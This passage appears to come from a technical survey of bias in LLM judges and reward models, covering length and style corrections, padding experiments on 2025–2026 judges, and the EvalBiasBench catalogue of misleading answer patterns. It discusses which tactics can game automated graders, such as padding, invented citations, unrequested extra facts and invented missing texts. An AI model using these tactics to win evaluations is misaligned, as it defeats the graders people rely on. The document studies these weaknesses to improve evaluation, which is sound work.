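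The researchers tried limits of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, as well as no limit, and found that 500 gave the best match with Chatbot Arena. The improvement was small, as the correlations with and without the rule differ by less than 0.01. Leaderboard users could also set the limit, K, themselves and choose a lower value if they wanted short answers.

The rule is easy to understand and doesn't change clear wins. But it can only reduce a win to a tie, so padding can still help. If padding turns a narrow loss into a narrow win, the rule converts the win into a tie, and the model still gains half a point. A model could also add 499 characters without penalty.

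### Controlling for style as well as length

Longer answers often have more headings, bold type and lists, and a correction for length alone may miss the effect of this formatting. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in August 2024 and described it in *Does style matter?* (2024). Chatbot Arena's verdicts come from human voters rather than an LLM judge, but the statistical method is nearly the same as AlpacaEval's.

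Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression in which every model has a strength β. Style control adds a term for the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z holds four differences, in length and in the counts of headings, bold elements and lists, and γ holds a coefficient for each. The strengths this regression estimates are the style-controlled scores.

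For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalises the result. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal in length (20/1,020, or 0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (20/60, or 0.33). AlpacaEval's formula would treat both gaps of 20 tokens alike. LMSYS's style control also uses one set of coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate φ for each.

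Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold type were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit of normalised length is one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists was due to length.

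Some rankings changed a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to 10th. LMSYS interprets these changes cautiously because the analysis is observational. Explaining the reasoning on a hard question may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the regression will attribute some of that benefit to style.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applies the same method to an LLM judge. Its benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The researchers tested style control by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about how to write.

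| Instruction to the model | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Chatty tone | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the score by nine points without style control and lowered it by two with style control. The paper concludes that nobody can game the corrected scores by changing length or markdown. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment tried only a few plain requests and no deliberate attack such as truncation.

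The markdown result is also odd. Adding markdown raised the model's score almost not at all without style control, but lowered it by nearly seven points with style control. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the correction penalized the model for an advantage it never had, or the judge was rewarding formatting enough to hide a real loss of quality.

Style control brought Arena-Hard-Auto closer to human votes. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's hard English prompts was 0.949 when the correction was applied only to the human votes, and 0.986 when it was applied to both. This is a fairer test than the one for AlpacaEval, because the human ranking was also corrected for its preference for length.

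### Which corrections are still in use in 2026

Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate in work on training. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026), a paper on learning from preference data, reports the raw and length-controlled win rates as its main results. The researchers trained four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and their method improved the length-controlled win rate on two of them.

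Style control is also still in use at Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena and was known for a time as LMArena. Arena publishes its leaderboards for text, vision, search and documents both with and without style control. Its open-source package, *Arena-Rank*, includes the extension of the Bradley–Terry model used for the style-controlled leaderboards.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, after newer models had begun to sound more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard, based on human votes, that also controls for length and markdown, as well as the time an answer takes to load.

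Arena has since used the same kind of regression to correct for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each effect.

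The changelog also records that in August 2025 Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default for its search leaderboard, after noticing that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. A length coefficient estimated on one kind of task may be wrong for another, so anyone who uses the method in another benchmark needs to estimate the coefficient again.

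## Do the judges of 2026 still favour longer answers?

A length correction is useful only while judges overrate long answers, and most of the evidence that they do comes from models from 2023 and 2024. Three 2026 studies of newer judges seem to contradict each other. *Reliability without Validity* reports almost no link between length and verdict in any of its 21 judges. Soumik found that two of five judges strongly preferred padded answers. A third study, from October, found that current judges penalise padding.

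### The same five judges in two tests

All five of Soumik's judges are also among the 21, so the disagreement isn't simply about different models.

*Reliability without Validity* uses 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, each with an expert's verdict. In March and April 2026, the researchers showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders. They computed the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means the length difference barely predicts which answer won. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Opus 4.6 (0.0032) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.0007), both released in February 2026, were even closer to zero.

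For 50 questions, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a base answer and an expanded version meant to elaborate without adding facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Since both have the same content, the right verdict is a tie. The padding score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so +0.44 means the longer answer won 22 more of the 50 pairs than the shorter one. Soumik also paired 25 complete answers of about 485 words with versions cut to roughly 40% of their length.

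| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt | Chose complete over cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

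Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear to have no length preference in one test and a strong preference for longer answers in the other. This is partly because MT-Bench contains many pairs in which one answer is clearly better, while Soumik's pairs are close calls by design. A small preference for length has far more effect on close calls. If a judge rates answers from 1 to 10 and gives the longer one an extra half point, an answer worth 8 beats an answer worth 5 whichever is longer, but if both are worth 7, the longer one always wins.

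That can't be the whole explanation. In the preference datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the preferred answer was the longer one slightly more than half the time. If the same is true of MT-Bench, even an unbiased judge should show a small positive correlation with length. Other studies from 2026 find one. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports a correlation of about +0.25 for its uncontrolled news summaries.

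The MT-Bench values are also surprisingly small. Even if length had no effect, chance would typically push a correlation based on 2,391 comparisons about 0.02 away from zero. All 21 values are closer to zero than that, so the differences between the judges in that column are not meaningful. A calculation error could produce values this small. Suppose answer A is 50 words longer than B and the judge picks it in both orders. If the analysis flips the verdict for the second order but not the length difference, the two entries cancel, and every consistent judge ends up near zero. The paper's definition of the measure leaves open how the researchers handled this step, so this is only a possibility.

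The paper cautions that it used a single prompt and one measure of length, and it doesn't claim the bias is gone. The researchers also switched off or minimised reasoning in models that normally think before answering. The paper still recommends that people who validate judges no longer treat length bias as a main concern. That advice looks premature, at least for judges like Llama 3.3 70B.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, supports Soumik's result for that model. It compares each judge's preference for longer answers with that of human annotators on the same pairs. Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers by 9.9 points more than people did, and GPT-4o-mini by 11.3 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less. A small preference for length should matter most in close calls. When the annotators called a tie and the judge didn't,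 the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

Soumik's scores have limits too. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 comes from a difference of six verdicts across 50 pairs, which could be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the expansion came out shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer. GPT-4o also went from neutral to clearly preferring the longer answer when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis. The paper claims that all five judges disliked the expanded answers, but this contradicts its tables and appears to be left over from an earlier analysis.

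The test with cut-off answers can't rule out a preference for length, because a judge that only counted words would also choose the complete answer every time. The test is informative mainly for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, because it shows that they weren't simply choosing the shorter text. Soumik ran all the experiments between April and June 2025, so the study describes the judges of 2025, although the paper appeared in 2026.

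### Padding the worse answer, then the better one

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five newer models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. It also included GPT-3.5 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for comparison.

Their 500 questions in mathematics and science come from CALM, an earlier catalogue of judge biases. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers to each. Both are meant to be correct and about equally long, but one is clear and the other is confusing or badly phrased. One question asks for the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, when the magazine costs half as much as a $4 book. The better answer works this out in 41 words. The worse one also reaches the right price, but it is written in slang and calls the reader "dude" at the end.

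GPT-4 Turbo then padded the answers, under instructions to add redundant phrases but no new information. The better answer about the pen grew to 79 words, with additions like "interestingly enough" and a second mention of the price. CALM pads only the worse answer, but Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better one in a separate test.

A judge may change its verdict for no reason when it sees the same prompt again, so the researchers sent every original prompt twice. Their measure, the excess, subtracts these random changes:

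excess = share of verdicts that change with the padding − share that change on a plain repetition

GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about 10 of 100 verdicts when the better answer was padded and about 3 of 100 when it was given the original prompt again, an excess of 7 per 100. This measure can understate an effect because there are only two possible verdicts, so a random change can undo one caused by the padding. If padding alone would change 20 of 100 verdicts and chance changes 10 of 100, chance will reverse about 2 of the 20 and change about 8 of the other 80. That leaves 26 visible changes and an excess of 16 rather than 20. The researchers call a reaction a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 per 100.

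The excess counts changes in either direction, so it has to be read together with accuracy, the share of verdicts for the better answer.

| Judge | Excess per 100, worse answer padded | Excess per 100, better answer padded | Accuracy, no padding | Accuracy, worse answer padded | Accuracy, better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 99% | 97% | 95% |
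| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 97% | 98% | 87% |

The five judges of 2026 penalise padding. Their accuracy fell by between 10 and 19 points when the better answer was padded and rose slightly when the worse one was. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards padding, and its accuracy rose by 9 points when the better answer was padded and fell by 14 when the worse one was.

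A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias against padding. The 2026 judges already chose the better answer at least 94% of the time, and padding the worse one gave them another reason to do so. Their verdicts barely changed, which looks like indifference to length. In the extreme case, a judge that rejected every padded answer without reading it would score 100% when the worse answer was padded and 0% when the better one was. Lukassen and colleagues therefore recommend placing each cue where it could lead the judge to the wrong verdict, or on both answers.

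The judge's prompt included an instruction not to let length influence the verdict, though it also listed depth and level of detail among the things to consider. The instruction may have kept some judges from rewarding length, but the newer ones still penalised padding. The study didn't test the judges without the instruction.

It is harder to say whether the newer judges are wrong to penalise padding, because no people judged the padded pairs. The better answer in each pair was better because it was clearer, and padding makes it less clear. A reader might reasonably prefer the slangy answer about the pen to a version that keeps announcing what it is about to subtract. Some padded answers do seem to be poor, since two of the 2026 judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. When padding the better answer changed one judge's verdict, it changed the other's on 46% of those prompts,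 compared with 10% of the rest.

GPT-4o is the only judge in all three studies, and it was close to neutral in each with the basic prompts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest padding scores in 2025, weren't in the October study. It's therefore unclear how much of the change comes from newer models and how much from different prompts and answers. For example, Soumik allowed ties and gave no instruction about length in the simple prompt.

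At least one judge available in late 2026 favours padding. Lukassen and colleagues mainly study typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. One of the eight they tested, Cloudflare's Clef Flash, favoured padding on either answer. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 97% when the better one was. Three others, including the widely studied Jev, clearly penalised padding on the better answer, and the rest reacted less.

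### Judges that dislike padding can still favour longer answers

Qwen3.8-27B seems to show the opposite preference in *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes medical language models and uses Qwen as one of two judges to compare their answers to 516 questions. The longer answer tended to do slightly better, with a correlation between relative length and the strength of the judge's preference of 0.14 for Qwen and 0.13 for the other judge, Gemma-4-31B.

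The judge could produce these results if it responds to what the extra text contains. The longer medical answer may mention another symptom or explain when to see a doctor, while the padded answer about the pen repeats a price. That would fit Hu and colleagues' theory of information mass. But the medical correlation doesn't show that the extra text was useful, and Qwen3.8-27B may have overrated it.

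Even a weak preference for longer answers can affect a close result. With Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, the model built with the paper's method beat MedGemma-27B in 52.8% of all comparisons, but in only 48.1% of those where the two answers' lengths were within 20% of each other. The winner changes, though some of the shift may be chance because the second figure is based on fewer pairs.

The association is stronger in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also covers medical answers. In one of its two datasets, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judge's ranking. In the other, a set of conversations, the rise ranged from 1.66 places after two turns to 3.00 after six. The researchers compared answers to the same question under the same judge and controlled for which model wrote them, so the result isn't just due to better models writing more. But a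 model may write more when it has more to say, and the researchers didn't pad answers to test the effect of length alone.

A test with reward models comes closer to separating the effect of explanation from that of repetition. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on solutions to school mathematics problems, which a model had rewritten to two to three times their length with more explanation and context but the same final answer. Four of the five chose the correct solution more often when it was the concise one. A Llama-based model from AllenAI had the largest gap of the four, choosing the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The exception, DeBERTa, did much better when the correct solution was verbose (83.7% against 49.5%). Additional explanation can therefore hurt too, at least on problems that need little of it, but the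 result may not carry over to LLM judges.

### Comparing answers from the same model

Another way to limit the influence of length and style is to have one model write both answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this in *JudgeBench* with 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They sampled several answers from GPT-4o to each question and checked them against the known solution. They kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers, and paired one of each.

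When GPT-4o writes both answers in a JudgeBench pair, they share its habits of formatting and phrasing. They should also usually be closer in length than answers from two different models, but JudgeBench doesn't set a length, so the answers can still differ in length and this can affect the judge's choice.

The judges of 2024 found these pairs hard. Tan and colleagues counted a pair as right only if the judge chose the correct answer in both orders, or chose it in one order and called a tie in the other. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o did this on 50.9% of the pairs. When the prompt told it to write its own solution first, the figure rose to 56.6%. The test was particularly hard for GPT-4o because it contains only questions that GPT-4o itself was unreliable on.

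The strongest judges of early 2026 choose the correct answer far more often than GPT-4o. In *Reliability without Validity*, which asked for a single verdict per pair of answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 96.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6% and GPT-4o 66.7%. A long, confident and wrong answer probably rarely fools a judge that can work out the solution.

Being good at spotting errors doesn't protect a judge from padding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 83.8% of the JudgeBench pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 on 81.7%, yet their padding scores were +0.40 and −0.12. When both answers are correct, checking for errors can't separate them, so the judge has to choose on some other basis.

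### What padding can still gain

Adding redundant sentences is a bad way to game any of the five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Padding an answer that is better than its rival loses it between 10 and 19 verdicts in 100, and padding a worse one makes it slightly less likely to win by mistake. The same padding could still help with an older judge such as Llama 3.3 70B, or with Clef Flash. Anyone who relies on a benchmark score therefore needs to know which judge and prompt produced it.

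Adding new material is a more promising way to cheat, and none of the three studies tests it directly. An answer about the pen could mention that the book, the magazine and the pen cost $7 together. This is correct and new, so it isn't strictly padding, but nobody asked for it. A judge that rewards depth and detail might well give credit for it. A test would need three versions of one answer, each lengthened by the same number of words, with a useful fact in the first, a true but irrelevant fact in the second and repetition in the third. Human readers would also have to rate the versions, because a judge that prefers the useful fact isn't being fooled.

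The October study also doesn't show how the judges treat padding in essays, advice and other open-ended writing, because its answers are short solutions with a definite result. Padding is easy to spot in a worked solution, but in a travel blog post about Hawaii, another paragraph on the beaches could be padding or the part the reader enjoys most. The study's comparisons were all pairwise, so they don't show whether padding raises or lowers the score of an answer judged on its own.

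## Which answer patterns fool judges, and how were they found?

Patterns other than padding can also fool judges. In 2024, Park and colleagues looked for them by studying judges' mistakes on existing tests. They published a catalogue of six patterns together with OffsetBias, a dataset for training judges to resist such patterns.

### From judges' mistakes to six patterns

The search had four steps:

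1. The researchers ran six judges on existing test sets and collected the pairs that the judges got wrong. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 3, Prometheus 2 and AutoJ. The test sets included LLMBar and HHH, which has pairs of answers that differ in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness.
2. They read the errors and guessed which feature of the wrong answer had attracted the judge.
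3. They tested each guess on further examples with the same feature, some from test sets and some written by hand.
4. They kept the guess if the judges consistently did worse on these examples, and dropped it if most judges did not.

The third step matters because a wrong answer usually differs from the right one in several ways, so a single error by the judge isn't enough to tell which difference misled it. The paper's appendix describes three guesses that failed the test.

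- Format. An instruction asks for an alternative to a wasteful food delivery system. The good answer proposes a central pick-up point, in one paragraph. The bad one is a bulleted list of general tips on food waste. The researchers suspected that judges liked the bullets.
- Overlap. A triangle has a base of 5 cm and a height of 6 cm. The good answer is "15cm²" and the bad one is "The area of the triangle is 30 square centimeters", which reuses words from the instruction but forgets to halve the product.
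- Kindness. The instruction is to sort four fruits alphabetically. The good answer is just the sorted list, while the bad one opens with a cheerful "Sure!" and then puts grape before apple.

A guess can easily go wrong. In the food example, the bulleted answer has about 130 words and the good one fewer than 60, so length alone could explain the error.

A pattern that Park and colleagues rejected may still fool some judges. They kept a pattern only if it hurt most of the judges they tried, all models from 2023 and 2024. Soumik's later markdown test showed that formatting clearly sways Gemini 2.5 Pro. Park and colleagues give no scores for the rejected patterns and no numerical threshold for keeping one, so we don't know how close format came to being a seventh pattern.

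These are the six patterns that survived:

- Length: the wrong answer is longer.
- Concreteness: the wrong answer contains specific details, such as figures, citations or technical terms.
- Empty reference: the user forgot to include a text, and the wrong answer invents it.
- Content continuation: the wrong answer carries on the input text instead of doing the task.
- Nested instruction: the wrong answer obeys an instruction inside the input text instead of the user's own.
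- Familiar knowledge: the wrong answer describes something well known that resembles what the user asked about.

Park and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. They found the patterns by examining judges' errors, so a pattern that rarely occurred in their test sets had little chance of being included.

### Eighty pairs for six patterns

The researchers built EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 answer pairs, to measure how well a judge resists each pattern. They began with the examples from the search, then edited, discarded or added pairs until they all agreed that in each pair one answer was objectively better and the worse one showed the intended pattern. There are 17 pairs for length, 14 for concreteness, 13 for empty reference and 12 for each of the other three patterns.

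In the length pairs, such as the two stories about sailors, the longer answer is the wrong one. In all the other pairs, neither answer is more than twice as long as the other. Length could still have some effect in those pairs, since an answer can be 80% longer than the other and stay within that limit.

Each judge sees every pair in both orders, which gives 160 verdicts. Guessing would score 50%.

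| Judge | All six patterns | Length | Concreteness | Continuation | Familiar knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.0% | 61.8% | 89.3% | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 53.8% | 47.1% | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2% | 23.5% | 53.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.0% | 20.6% | 60.7% | 87.5% | 45.8% |
| AutoJ | 37.5% | 11.8% | 46.4% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
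| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.4% | 17.6% | 46.4% | 29.2% | 45.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.7% | 35.3% | 42.9% | 62.5% | 45.8% |
| PandaLM | 18.1% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 41.7% | 37.5% |

GPT-4o looks nearly immune in these four columns. The empty-reference pairs lower its overall score and account for 13 of its 21 wrong verdicts. It got 91.7% of the nested-instruction verdicts right.

As with LLMBar, some of the low scores are partly due to how the researchers chose the pairs. The search started from errors by GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Prometheus 2 and AutoJ, among others, and some of those errors ended up in the benchmark. But PandaLM, Mixtral and Phi-3 weren't used in the search, and PandaLM has the lowest score, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

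The patterns also affect judges differently. GPT-3.5 usually resisted content continuation but was usually fooled by length. RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model, judged every concreteness pair correctly but only 47.1% of the length pairs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the biases depend on the model and that some advanced proprietary models are more robust.

### Figures and citations

One of the concreteness pairs answers the question "Is exercise good for mental health?" The first answer cites a 2019 study published by "the APA", which supposedly found that at least 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week reduces symptoms and can even cure them. The second answer, which is better, says only that regular exercise can improve mental health and is worth trying. GPT-4o chose the second answer, while GPT-3.5, PandaLM, AutoJ, Llama 3 8B and the larger Prometheus 2 chose the first.

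AutoJ's explanation counts the citation in the first answer's favour under specificity, accuracy, richness of information and completeness. Prometheus 2 expands "APA" to the American Psychological Association and describes the claim as backed by scientific research. Neither explanation mentions the cure.

A judge that can't search the web can't check whether the study exists, and a genuine citation would be a good reason to prefer an answer. The first answer is worse because it claims that exercise cures mental illness. Without that claim, the label would be hard to defend. So the pair shows only that a citation shouldn't outweigh a serious overstatement, not that a judge should ignore citations.

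Other catalogues call this pattern authority bias or citation bias. Gu and colleagues warn that it encourages hallucination, because the judge gives credit for details whether or not they are true. A model can easily make up a percentage, and a judge often can't check it.

Judges from 2025 resist the pattern much better. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it on a larger scale, starting from pairs of answers with human preference labels. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash add specific details to the worse answer and remove them from the better one, changing as little else as possible. In their illustration of the pattern, the wrong answer contains the claim that 0.110 is "0.20 greater than 0.90". Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept the 362 for which its verdict still matched the human label.

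Their measure counts only the verdicts that were right before the rewriting:

flip rate = verdicts right before and wrong after / verdicts right before

| Judge | Flip rate for concreteness |
|---|---|
| AutoJ | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4% |

The flip rates for strong judges may be too low, because the test excluded pairs in which the added details fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those pairs would probably have fooled other strong judges too. But the rates also include a few verdicts that would have changed if the judge had simply repeated the same comparison. The gap between AutoJ and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far too large for either problem to explain.

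### Carrying on the input text

A judge with content-continuation bias rates answers that continue the user's text higher than answers that follow the instruction. For example, a user pastes in the opening of a story, in which a lighthouse keeper wakes to find the lamp out, and asks for a one-sentence summary. One answer is "A lighthouse keeper wakes up and discovers that the lamp has gone out." The other continues the story, with the keeper climbing the stairs and finding wet footprints that lead to the lamp. The biased judge picks the second answer, even though it isn't a summary.

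Park and colleagues note that weak models sometimes write such answers, so this pattern can arise without anyone trying to game the judge. They suggest that the judge may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so a judge that has just read the opening of a story may assign the highest probability to more of the story.

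The paper doesn't test this explanation, but its data could be used to check it. If the explanation is right, the continuation should probably do better when it comes directly after the input text than when the summary comes between them. But the paper reports only the average over the two orders.

Content continuation was also the easiest of the six patterns for most judges to resist. Of the 18 judges and reward models in the paper's results, only PandaLM and the smaller Prometheus 2 scored below 50%.

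### The well-known version

In a familiar-knowledge pair, the question is about something that resembles a common fact or saying but differs from it in an important way. One example is LLMBar's question about "smaller fish to fry".

In another example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks what someone means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." This reverses the idiom "break the ice", so the speaker was too shy to start a conversation and the awkwardness remained. The wrong answer says that the speaker made an effort to get people talking despite feeling nervous, which is roughly what breaking the ice means and the opposite of what the speaker said.

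Zhou and colleagues use this example to argue that familiar knowledge is a judgment error rather than a bias. On their definition, a judge is biased if its verdict changes systematically when something irrelevant to the task changes and the quality of the answers stays the same. A judge that picks the wrong answer here has misjudged the quality itself, because it misunderstood the sentence. They therefore leave familiar knowledge out of their own list of 12 biases.

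The EvalBiasBench scores give this argument some support. A judge that can't tell which answer is right should score about 50%, and one that is drawn to the wrong answer should score lower. On the familiar-knowledge pairs, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and the smaller Prometheus 2 all scored 45.8%, which is close to guessing. On the length pairs, they scored 20.6%, 35.3% and 17.6%, respectively. AutoJ is the exception, at 20.8% on familiar knowledge.

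This isn't conclusive, since a judge could also reach 45.8% if half of the pairs were easy for it and the rest strongly misled it. The kind of test that Zhou and colleagues want would also be difficult to run, because an editor can add a citation to an answer without changing the rest, but can't make the answer about the ice more familiar without making it wrong.

If the judge merely fails to understand the question, a more capable judge should fix the problem, and GPT-4o did get 95.8% of these verdicts right. But someone choosing which answers to submit benefits from the familiar version if the judge picks it more often than it should, whatever the reason.

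### What a score on a dozen pairs can show

Each of the 12 pairs counts for 8.3 percentage points. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B by 16.7 points on familiar knowledge, a difference of only four verdicts out of 24.

The 24 verdicts the paper lists for a 12-pair pattern aren't independent, because a judge that is fooled by a wrong answer in one order will often be fooled by it in the other. It's safer to treat each pair as a single observation.

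The Wilson interval, which Zhou and colleagues use for their own benchmark, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a score p on n observations:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With n = 12, Llama 3 70B's 75.0% on familiar knowledge has an interval from 47% to 91%. If all 24 verdicts were independent, the interval would still be wide, from 55% to 88%. The intervals below use the number of pairs as n and are approximate, because a judge may get one verdict in a pair right and the other wrong.

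| Judge and pattern | Pairs | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, length | 17 | 91.2% | 69–98% |
| GPT-3.5, length | 17 | 20.6% | 8–44% |
| PandaLM, concreteness | 14 | 14.3% | 4–40% |
| GPT-3.5, continuation | 12 | 87.5% | 60–97% |
| GPT-3.5, familiar knowledge | 12 | 45.8% | 22–71% |

GPT-3.5's bias toward long answers is clear even with so few pairs, because the whole interval lies below 50%. Its result on familiar knowledge is too imprecise to show whether it strongly favors the wrong answer, guesses, or gets most pairs right. The overall scores are more precise because they use 80 pairs, with intervals of 78–93% for GPT-4o, 65–83% for Llama 3 70B, 35–56% for GPT-3.5 and 11–28% for PandaLM. The intervals for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B overlap, but both lie entirely above those for the other two judges.

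The researchers selected and wrote the pairs to be misleading, but the intervals cover only the sampling error that would arise if the pairs had been picked at random from a large pool. Park and colleagues concede that the models people actually evaluate may not produce some of these wrong answers, and they recommend EvalBiasBench only as a supporting benchmark. A judge that scores 45% therefore isn't necessarily wrong more than half the time in ordinary use.

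### Runs on later judges

The most recent broad set of EvalBiasBench scores seems to be from January 2025. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports 86.3% for the 8-billion-parameter judge it describes, 89.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and 72.5% for GPT-4o-mini. It gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show which patterns still fooled each judge.

It also reports 76.3% for GPT-4o, compared with 86.9% in the original paper. A different prompt or version of GPT-4o might explain the drop, but sample size doesn't, because the pairs are the same. The drop is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B in the original results, so comparing scores across papers is risky.

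EvalBiasBench has also been used to test judges that score one answer at a time, which Park and colleagues excluded from their study. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rate its answers from 1 to 5, five times each. They measured how well the repeated scores agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scoring. With a reference answer and written criteria, alpha was 0.865 for GPT-4o and 0.768 for Llama. With neither, it was 0.811 and 0.753.

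These figures show that the judges mostly repeated their scores, not that the scores were right. A judge that gave the invented cure a 5 every time would be perfectly consistent. The judges also had more help than usual, because GPT-4o had written the criteria and was told to encourage lower scores for the biased answers.

There appear to be no published EvalBiasBench scores for the frontier judges of late 2025 or 2026. Producing them would take little work, because Park and colleagues have released the pairs and the scripts, and a full run takes only 160 short verdicts. However, a high score would be hard to interpret, because the pairs have been public since 2024 and a newer model may have been trained on them and their labels.

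## What happens when an instruction refers to a text that is missing?

A user types "Summarise the article below" but forgets to paste the article. One model answers, "There's no article in your message. Could you paste it?" Another answers, "The article describes how a coastal town rebuilt its harbour after a storm, and argues that early planning kept the cost down." The first answer is better because it lets the user fix the problem in seconds. The second model made up its summary, and a user who hasn't read the real article may not notice.

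Empty-reference bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer that invents the missing text over one that says the text is missing. Park and colleagues included it in their catalogue because weak models often respond to input that isn't there. The researchers count an answer as good if it either asks the user about the missing text or admits uncertainty.

The "reference" in the name is the text that the instruction refers to, not a reference answer, which is a model solution that some judges receive for comparison. A judge can have either one without the other. If it has a reference answer but no article, that answer could be a request for the article, which would make the right choice much easier.

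### Why the invented summary can win

The invented summary has the form and tone of a finished task, and it contains statements a judge can credit. Suppose a rubric has four criteria: the answer states the article's main point, gives a supporting detail, reads as a summary and agrees with the article. The invented summary appears to meet the first three, while the request for the article meets none of them. The judge can't check the fourth without the article, but may mark it as met too if it doesn't notice that the article is missing.

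The judge's prompt can make this worse. For most of their training data, Park and colleagues used LLMBar's prompt, which has the judge consider first whether an output "honestly/precisely/closely executes the instruction". The word "executes" favours the summary, because asking for the missing article doesn't execute anything, even though "honestly" favours asking.

### Scores on 13 pairs

The 13 empty-reference pairs in EvalBiasBench give 26 verdicts per judge. The Wilson intervals below again count each pair once.

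| Judge or reward model | Right verdicts (of 26) | Score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B (reward model) | 22 | 84.6% | 58–96% |
| Starling-RM-34B (reward model) | 22 | 84.6% | 58–96% |
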